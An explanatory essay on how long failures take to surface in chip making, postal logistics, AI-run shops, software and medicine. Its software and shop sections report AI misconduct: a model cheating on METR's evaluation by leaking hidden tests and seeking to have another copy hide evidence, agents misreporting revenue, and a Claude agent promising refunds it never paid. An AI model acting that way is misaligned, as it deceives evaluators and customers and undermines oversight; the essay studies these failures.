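Here *F* is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing stands for, *E* is the activation energy (the energy barrier of the process that wears the chip out), *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If a chip normally runs at 55°C and *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, *F* is about 78, so six weeks of testing stand for almost nine years of normal use.

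The conversion depends heavily on *E*, which differs between wear processes. If the process that eventually causes the chip to fail has an *E* of 0.5, *F* is about 22 and the same test simulates only two and a half years. Even if a manufacturer tests 231 chips, a common number, and all survive, the true failure rate over the simulated period could still be as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence. The test also covers only the voltages and temperatures the engineers thought of.

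Conditions outside the intended range played a large part in Intel's trouble with its 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors, which went on sale in October 2022 and October 2023. Some of them began to crash after a period of normal use. People suspected motherboard settings early on, and users tried new ones that limited the power a processor could draw. According to TweakTown's *Intel officially responds to 13th and 14th Gen CPU instability reports*, this seemed to work at first, but then more instability appeared. Before Intel had explained the fault, one customer, the Australian developer Alderon Games, claimed a 100% failure rate among affected processors over three to four months of its own testing.

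Intel explained the instability in its 13th and 14th generation processors in stages during 2024. In June, it fixed a feature that failed to switch off at high temperatures, according to HotHardware's *Intel Details Root Cause Of 14th/13th Gen CPU Instability Issues*. The Rossmann Group wiki gives 22 July as the date when Intel announced that its tests on returned processors had found faulty microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor) requesting the wrong voltages. Intel promised a patch for the root cause of the high voltages, but after releasing it, described it as a partial mitigation in *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*.

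The full diagnosis followed in late September. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, written for Intel, traced the problem to a clock tree circuit, part of the network that keeps a processor's components in step. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit, which raised the minimum voltage the processor needed to run reliably. BetaNews' *Intel finally diagnoses the root cause of Core 13th and 14th Gen* lists four operating conditions that Intel said could cause this increase, including the motherboard settings that people had suspected early on. The diagnosis came about 23 months after the 13th generation first went on sale and 11 months after the 14th.

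Intel had sold these processors in very large numbers, so it had many outcomes to count, and it could not alter what happened on its customers' machines. But ambiguity slowed the diagnosis, because a crash could come from the game, the graphics driver, the memory or the motherboard, and several real faults overlapped. XMG (2024), a laptop maker's overview, discusses false positives and a separate fault, the oxidation of vias (tiny vertical connections between layers of wiring). The evidence was also scattered. According to the Rossmann Group wiki, Intel took support requests directly only from people who had bought a boxed processor, and sent everyone else to the company that had sold them the computer or the chip.

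Exposure kept growing during the investigation. Microcode can stop a processor from requesting too much voltage but cannot reverse ageing that has already happened, so Intel also extended its warranties.

### Deliveries that happen only on the scanner

The person waiting for a parcel knows whether it arrived that day, but the sender, the delivery company's managers and anyone who publishes delivery statistics rely on scans. At the US Postal Service (USPS), a stop-the-clock scan such as "Delivered", "Available for Pickup" or "No Access" records that the carrier has delivered a package or tried to. Carriers are supposed to make these scans at the point of delivery.

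The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) counted about 1.1 million stop-the-clock scans that carriers made at their own delivery units (local depots) in February 2025. USPS handles roughly seven billion packages a year, so this is well under 1% of a month's total. Some early scans are deliberate. FreightWaves' *USPS responds to claims of its handling of late mail* quotes a letter to senators in which a senior official in the inspector general's office wrote that parcels "were scanned as undeliverable to stop the clock".

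The auditors found a much larger gap in the figures for delayed mail, which local managers count and report themselves. In February and March 2025 they revisited 21 delivery units and found 133,863 delayed pieces at 20 of them. Those 20 units had reported 37,392, or about 28%. Ten had reported none, nine had reported too few, and one had reported the right number. The auditors attributed the underreporting to lack of time, ignorance of the rules and competing priorities. When a unit reports no delayed mail, managers higher up assume it has none.

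USPS management rejected the finding. It objected that the auditors had chosen underperforming units and had run their national check on a Monday, the heaviest day of the week. On that Monday, 10 March 2025, only 4,507 of 18,379 units reported any delayed mail. The auditors replied that a heavy day should have produced more reports of delay. They have the stronger argument about the Monday, but management has a point about the selection, because the auditors cannot estimate the size of the national gap from 21 units with a history of problems.

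These false figures lasted for years, although customers could see the same day whether a package had arrived. In audits during the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, the inspector general's staff found scanning problems at all 72 units they visited, and customers were complaining about packages scanned as delivered somewhere else. A single complaint proves little, since a thief or a neighbour may have the package. The scanners also record where each scan takes place, so managers had the evidence, but many told the auditors that they did not know which reports to use or how to open them. Outside scrutiny seemed to help, as improper scans later fell at 58 of the 72 units. WTKR's *USPS inspector general audit finds delayed mail, missing arrow keys* reported that auditors still found improper scanning and tens of thousands of delayed pieces at Virginia units in February 2026.

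An automated check can also stop working without anyone noticing. USPS's Automated Package Verification system compares the postage on a package with measurements from sorting machines. Morton, in *USPS Coding Error Missed $22.6 Million In Postage*, reports that USPS failed to add the updated name of one type of machine to the system's list of trusted equipment. From March 2026 the system ignored 30 to 50 million scans a week. The inspector general put uncollected postage by the end of May at $22.6 million, and $6.1 million in customer overpayments also went undetected. The errors occurred every day, but the amounts were too small for individual customers to report, and those who underpaid had no reason to complain.

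### Ordering again before the last order arrives

Stock control adds another difficulty, because a manager must place new orders before seeing the effects of earlier ones. Management students learn about this from the Beer Distribution Game, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sterman used the game as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a 1987 working paper published in *Management Science* in 1989.

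Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week every player fills incoming orders from stock and orders more beer from the next player up the chain. Beer takes three to four weeks to arrive if the supplier has it, and longer if not. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs $1. The team with the lowest total cost wins a small pot of money. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers want four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week until the game ends after about 36 weeks.

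That single change caused large swings. The retailer's stock fell, then the wholesaler's and so on up the chain, and players ordered more in response. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. Backlogs averaged 35 cases at their worst, usually between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived, and about five weeks later surpluses peaked at an average of 40 cases.

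The system is too complex to calculate the best possible play, so Sterman built a benchmark by simulating an ordering rule that used only the information available to the players and searching for the settings that cost least. On average, teams spent ten times as much as this benchmark. A better rule might exist, so they were at least that far from the true optimum.

Players repeatedly made the mistake of largely ignoring beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes. He estimated that players gave beer on order only about a third of the weight they gave to stock in hand, and only five of the 44 gave it more than two thirds. Most players blamed outside events for the swings that their own orders had caused. Their weekly stock records were accurate, but the delay made it hard to connect a surplus with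 a decision made several weeks earlier.

Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because the rest contained bookkeeping errors, and the players weren't allowed to talk, so they knew less about one another than real firms do. The general lesson about delay still holds despite both problems. Software could follow it easily, since the best settings in the simulation counted every case on order in full.

### Shops run by AI

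In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, put one of them in charge of a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as wholesaler. This first phase of Project Vend lasted a month, according to the journalist Al-Sibai.

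The shop's net value fell over that month. Anthropic traced the steepest drop to a large purchase of metal cubes, which staff had been ordering half as a joke and which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anyone who compared a cube's purchase and selling prices could have seen the loss on the day of the sale. But fast feedback did not correct Claudius. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

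Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a more successful second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Newer models ran the shop, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash also tripled the refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue. Someone who looked only at the number of discounts would have thought the new manager a great success, but Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money in spite of Seymour Cash.

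The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In one message Seymour Cash reported revenue so far of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error was harmless, but nobody would have spotted it from the gap alone.

Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and number of shops over the same period, so even good accounts could not show which change worked. Its staff were also growing tired of pestering Claudius for deals, so the accounts did not show how the shop would cope with determined customers. Some failures would have taken far longer to show up in the accounts. For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

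Andon Labs has since opened shops to the public. Its San Francisco store opened in April 2026 under an agent named Luna, with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna estimated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and the store had lost about $13,000 by then, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the opening, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relayed a local news report, described the store as "losing money fast".

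The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona, opened the same month. In its early weeks it took more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* noted that much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs, so it was too early to tell from the balance whether Mona was managing badly or the business was just new. The evidence was clearer by November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the AI model were at least as high as the day's sales, so accounts that left out those fees would make the café look healthier.

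A shopkeeper can't easily fake a bank balance, but the balance reflects only part of what people want from a shop. Republic World mentions an earlier Andon Labs simulation of a vending machine business, in which a Claude agent promised customers refunds and never paid them. Each unpaid refund left the balance higher than paying it would have, and only the customers' own records would have exposed the missing payments.

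### Profiles

| | Chip manufacturing | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Minutes to three months in the fab; months to years for wear in use | Same day for a delivery; weeks for a stock order; months for the profitability of a new shop |
| Comparable outcomes | Hundreds of chips per wafer and tens of thousands of wafers a month at a large fab | Millions of deliveries a day for a national carrier; perhaps ten sales a day for a small shop |
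| Ambiguity | Low at the die test; high for crashes in customers' machines | Low for whether a parcel came; higher for why it did not, for swings in stock and for early losses |
| Independence of the record | High for customers' tests and returned chips; lower where a model predicts measurements or selects the wafers to measure | High for recipients and bank balances; low for carriers' scans and managers' own counts of delayed mail |

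## Software

Programmers often learn of a mistake within minutes. They write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. A large project may run thousands of them after every change. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for. At the end of 2011, a programmer added a feature to OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, and a mistake in the feature let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Nobody reported the flaw, later named Heartbleed, until April 2014.

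Software is also where people have deployed AI most extensively, so it offers the most evidence on how AI performs when some results arrive in seconds and others take years.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) helps to explain why AI became good at programming early. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. A new diet is the opposite. Anybody can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that does people any good. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

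- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, so a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score.

In reinforcement learning, the training method Wei has in mind, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process adjusts it towards the ones that scored well. A task that meets the conditions allows a huge number of these adjustments.

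Three of the conditions correspond to terms in the formula for detection time. Fast checks make *L* small, checking many solutions at once makes *r* large, and a check that tracks quality closely keeps *n* small. So the tasks that are easiest to train an AI on are largely the ones where people would notice its failures soonest. But none of the five conditions requires that the AI be unable to tamper with the check.

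Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that researchers have proposed. But he points out that virtually all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. This weakens the evidence, because very few of their tasks could have contradicted the law.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reaches a similar view from practice in *What's Easy Now?* He predicts that in the long run coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own) will find tasks easy if they get accurate feedback and hard if they don't. He and Wei disagree about websites. Wei says any layperson can quickly check whether a site like Instagram works. Brooker expects websites to stay hard because only people can judge whether a site is easy to use, and their judgments are slow and inconsistent. He thinks a database's storage engine will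 be easier, since engineers can write down exactly what it must do and have software check it. He and Wei may both be right, because they are considering different outcomes. A visitor can tell within a minute whether the buttons work, but not whether the site is pleasant to use or leaks passwords.

### Months of work in one area, days in another

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much easy checking helps AI with software engineering (SWE). It uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. The post estimates that this horizon is about 20 times longer, and possibly well over 100 times longer, on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on the standard task suite of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities.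 The earlier estimate was about four times.

He attributes this to easy checking, which helps in two ways. Developers can train AI on tasks that are easy to check, and the AI can check its own work while doing them. It writes a set of tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and repeats this for days. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a failing test exposes it. On some tasks, developers could score the result afterwards but the AI can't check its work along the way. It then has to notice mistakes on its own, and it is often poor at that.

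One researcher tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was of low quality and at least one of the programs had bugs and missing features. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, it made between a few days and just over a week of progress. These are his own estimates, and he did not disclose the tasks.

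The same post guesses that AI does worse on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, with a time horizon two or three times shorter. On these figures, an AI that can do a working year of easy-to-check programming could do about two and a half weeks' work on METR's suite and about one week of ordinary company work. Pension funds and schools have nothing like a test suite, so impressive programming results are weak evidence that an AI would manage either well.

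They are still some evidence of general progress, and the Redwood author took them as a sign that AI was advancing faster than he had thought. But he also found that AIs have poor judgment in many areas where training is harder, that this judgment improves more slowly than their other abilities, and that it doesn't transfer well from one area to another. People will tend to see AI succeed first on work they can check, which may lead them to trust it with work they can't check.

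### Three scores for one model

An AI can also cheat fast checks. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

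The model's score depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. METR instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

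Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheating it missed would count as a success. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, as they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Christiano's story has the same problem, since training penalises only the frauds that people discover.

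### An exam with broken questions

A benchmark can also mislead when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, gave models real problems from open-source software and used tests to judge their solutions. It became a standard way of comparing models. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, partly because of contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the material in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

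In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation too. The best models' pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

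Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct solutions and made models look worse than they were. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The engineers labeled 9.4% of all tasks with this second flaw, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. This flaw is probably easier to miss because there is no failed test to investigate.

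If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. A model could pass those through a lenient test, a lucky guess or a remembered answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

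SWE-bench Verified remained in wide use for about 18 months, and OpenAI's endorsement of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five. Both benchmarks had automatic scoring and thousands of expert users. OpenAI thinks flaws in benchmark tasks are now easier to find because better models can help inspect them.

### Twice as many changes, with less human review

Companies also judge programmers by quick indicators. A common one is the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for colleagues to review before merging into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

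The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Since developers chose when to start using AI, the researchers compared each one's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, though other methods gave smaller figures. They also checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

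Review, which the company's target did not measure, changed even more. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start on a bug fix than on a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these short-term measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Much of the AI-written code was also under six months old when the study ended. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, which may be less likely when fewer people read the code.

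This company may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that people continued to review about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Reviewers did write fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds.

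To study how much of the extra code reaches users, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the AI tools combined, commits (the individual changes programmers record) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly.

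Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had yet to find them. An app developer can count commits the same day but needs months to learn whether anybody wants the app.

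### Following the code for months

It takes longer to find out whether AI makes code harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain vanished after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% and stayed up, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41%. By the paper's estimate, these problems later slowed the projects down, so a manager who judged Cursor after four weeks would have overestimated its benefit.

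Newer tools have not clearly removed the problem. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites a study of autonomous agents in which warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 39%. But warnings and complexity are only indicators, and the evidence on actual faults is mixed.

The unfavourable evidence includes *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which tracked agent-written and human-written code in 182 projects after merging. Both received about the same total maintenance, but agent-written code received corrective changes at a 46% higher rate. When a project's share of agent-written code rose, corrective work tended to rise the following month, including corrections made by people.

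Other studies favour AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human commits. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's in all four stages of the projects, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

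The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) followed AI-written code in a working system for a year. The AI code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, a problem programmers see at once, and they reverted it less often after merging. But the computing resources used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times their starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by humans. Tests don't catch this kind of gradual increase.

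*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) started from 37,623 pull requests and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures, the five AI agents it studied differed more from one another than from people.

Some studies are also too small to settle the matter. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) detected no difference in how long human code and code by the agent Devin lasted before somebody changed it. But within the 31 projects that contained both, its method could have detected a difference only if people changed one kind about three times as fast as the other. The paper also found no sign that agents' code needs more defect fixes, which conflicts with the 46% figure.

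Small sample size would be an even greater obstacle for a single company, because it has one codebase and usually adopts AI once. If its code became harder to change, the company would struggle to tell whether the cause was AI, the product's growth or the loss of experienced staff.

### How long security flaws stay hidden

Security flaws have the longest well-measured latency in software. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated when flaws entered large open-source projects by examining the history of the lines that each fix changed. The average flaw had existed for about four years when it was fixed, with averages of about two years for the Chromium browser and seven for OpenSSL. These lifetimes include only flaws that were eventually found and fixed, so the true average is probably longer. Attackers also have good reason to keep quiet about the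 flaws they find.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits. The AI tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. They introduced problems of all kinds, most of them minor, and 22.7% of these were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old, which suggests that developers fix most problems early or leave them. For example, an agent added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, and it was still there when the researchers checked. The study followed only AI-written commits, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer problems behind. Many of the warnings also concern code that no attacker could exploit.

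AI is also finding old flaws. The Redwood author, who tested AI on well-defended targets, reported that it was good at this work with moderate help, but withheld his results. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times.

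Discoveries like these do not yet show that flaws last less time before they are found. At first they can raise the average age of the flaws being found, because AI is clearing a backlog that people had missed. Suppose every flaw has the same chance of discovery each month, regardless of age, and the average lifetime is four years. If AI suddenly doubled that chance, the number of discoveries would double at once. But a year later the average age of the flaws being found would still be about 3.9 years. After four years it would be about three, and it would approach two only slowly.

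The number of discoveries would rise sooner, but it would also rise if AI were adding more flaws. Researchers can't tell these causes apart without knowing how many flaws remain undiscovered, which nobody can count. So it is too early in 2026 to say whether AI is shortening the lifetimes of flaws. AI has clearly found some very old flaws, but exposure keeps growing as it adds code faster than people can read it.

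### Profile

| | Faults that tests or users notice | Maintainability | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Seconds to days | Months to years | About four years on average, among flaws that somebody found |
| Comparable outcomes | Thousands of test runs a day in a large project | Hundreds of thousands of commits across public projects, but only one codebase for most companies | Few serious flaws a year in most projects |
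| Ambiguity | Low when a test fails; higher when one passes, because it may check too little | High, since growth and staff changes also make code harder to change | Low once somebody finds the flaw; high for whether attackers used it |
| Independence of the record | High for customers' reports; low where the AI writes the tests or can reach them | High for the history of changes; lower where AI reviews the code | High when outsiders find and report flaws; attackers leave many out |

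## Medicine

A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent heart attacks may wait ten years to learn whether it works. Doctors therefore rely on earlier measures. They lower blood pressure in the hope of preventing strokes and shrink tumours in the hope of prolonging lives. Researchers sometimes run large trials to check whether strokes and deaths became less common. Few fields have compared early measures with later outcomes so often, and the early measures have sometimes been badly wrong.

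### What makes a surrogate valid

In a medical trial, a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage stands in for the outcome that patients care about, such as survival. It has to do more than predict that outcome. Suppose cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but only because they were healthier to begin with and healthier patients' tumours respond to almost any drug. A new drug could then shrink many tumours without extending anyone's life.

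In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria that deal with this problem, which the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* summarises. The treatment has to change the surrogate, the surrogate has to affect the outcome, and the relation between surrogate and outcome has to be the same with and without the treatment. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure should face the same risk of a stroke whether or not a drug produced that reading. A drug that also damages the heart would break this rule. The guideline describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

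*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels of evidence for surrogate endpoints, commonly used by bodies that decide which treatments a health system will pay for. The weakest is a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the outcome. A stronger one is an association in individual patients, such as longer survival among those whose tumours shrank. The strongest comes from randomised trials that measured both, and shows that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* explains that, with enough such trials, researchers can estimate how much a drug must improve the surrogate before it should be expected to extend life.

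The best evidence that an early measure predicts a late outcome is scarce because each trial supplies only one data point. Ten trials with 1,000 patients each give ten points, and all ten may have tested older drugs that work differently from the new drug. Combining several early measures into one index, as some economists do in education, still requires past data on the late outcome.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and killed patients

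A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths, but no large randomised trial had shown that it saved lives.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a dangerous heart rhythm disorder. A similar drug, encainide, reached the market in 1987. Doctors already knew that drugs of this general kind could make a patient's rhythm worse. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey of 65 university cardiologists, 98% had seen this happen. Even so, about 200,000 people were taking flecainide or encainide by April 1989, and FDA officials believed that most of them did not have a life-threatening disorder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*.

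The US government-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack survivors in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that suppressed extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned only those who responded to that drug or a placebo. This made the trial an unusually clean test of the surrogate, because the drugs had suppressed extra beats in every patient who entered the main trial. Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists 1,455 patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos before those two drugs were stopped.

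On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The organisers stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder warning signs would have seen nothing unusual.

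Enough people were taking the drugs for the extra deaths to be detectable. If doctors had known that 3.5% of such patients normally die within ten months, then by the formula for *n*, about 450 treated patients would have been enough to detect a rise to 8.3%, with one false alarm per 100,000. Hundreds of times as many people were taking the drugs. But people with heart disease often die of it, so a doctor who lost a patient could not tell that the drug was responsible. The placebo group showed how many such patients died without the drugs.

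National death records did not reveal the harm either. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) responded to Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which alleged that drugs of this type had killed as many Americans as a war. Anderson and colleagues compared drug sales with the US death rate from coronary heart disease, which fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990. The rate did not rise above its trend when sales of the two drugs grew or dip below it when sales collapsed after CAST. They concluded that a toll of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year was easy to rule out.

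They may be right, since most users were probably at lower risk than the patients in CAST. But 6,000 deaths a year would have added only about 2.4 per 100,000 to a death rate that was already falling by almost five per 100,000 a year. A toll of one or two thousand could easily have gone unnoticed in these figures. Although the death records were independent and nearly complete, it took a trial of about 1,500 people to reveal the drugs' harm.

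CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine, which also failed. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had cardiac arrests, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it. Doctors may since have applied CAST's results too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied.

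### Cancer drugs approved before the proof

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness if it improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA created this programme, called accelerated approval, in response to patients who wanted faster access. The delay in feedback is explicit, because patients take the drug while the confirmatory trial is still running.

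*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. A drug can have several approved uses, each for a different cancer.

| | Number of 90 uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the approval** | | |
| Benefit verified | 51 | 57% |
| Confirmation still under way | 23 | 26% |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 18% |
| **Effect on survival** | | |
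| Evidence that patients live longer | 27 | 30% |
| No evidence that they do | 30 | 33% |
| Unknown | 33 | 37% |

The FDA had verified 51 of the 90 uses, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 verified uses lacked it. One reason is that a confirmatory trial can rely on another measure, such as how long patients live before their cancer grows. Delaying that growth may itself be worthwhile. A real survival benefit can also be hard to detect, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer advances.

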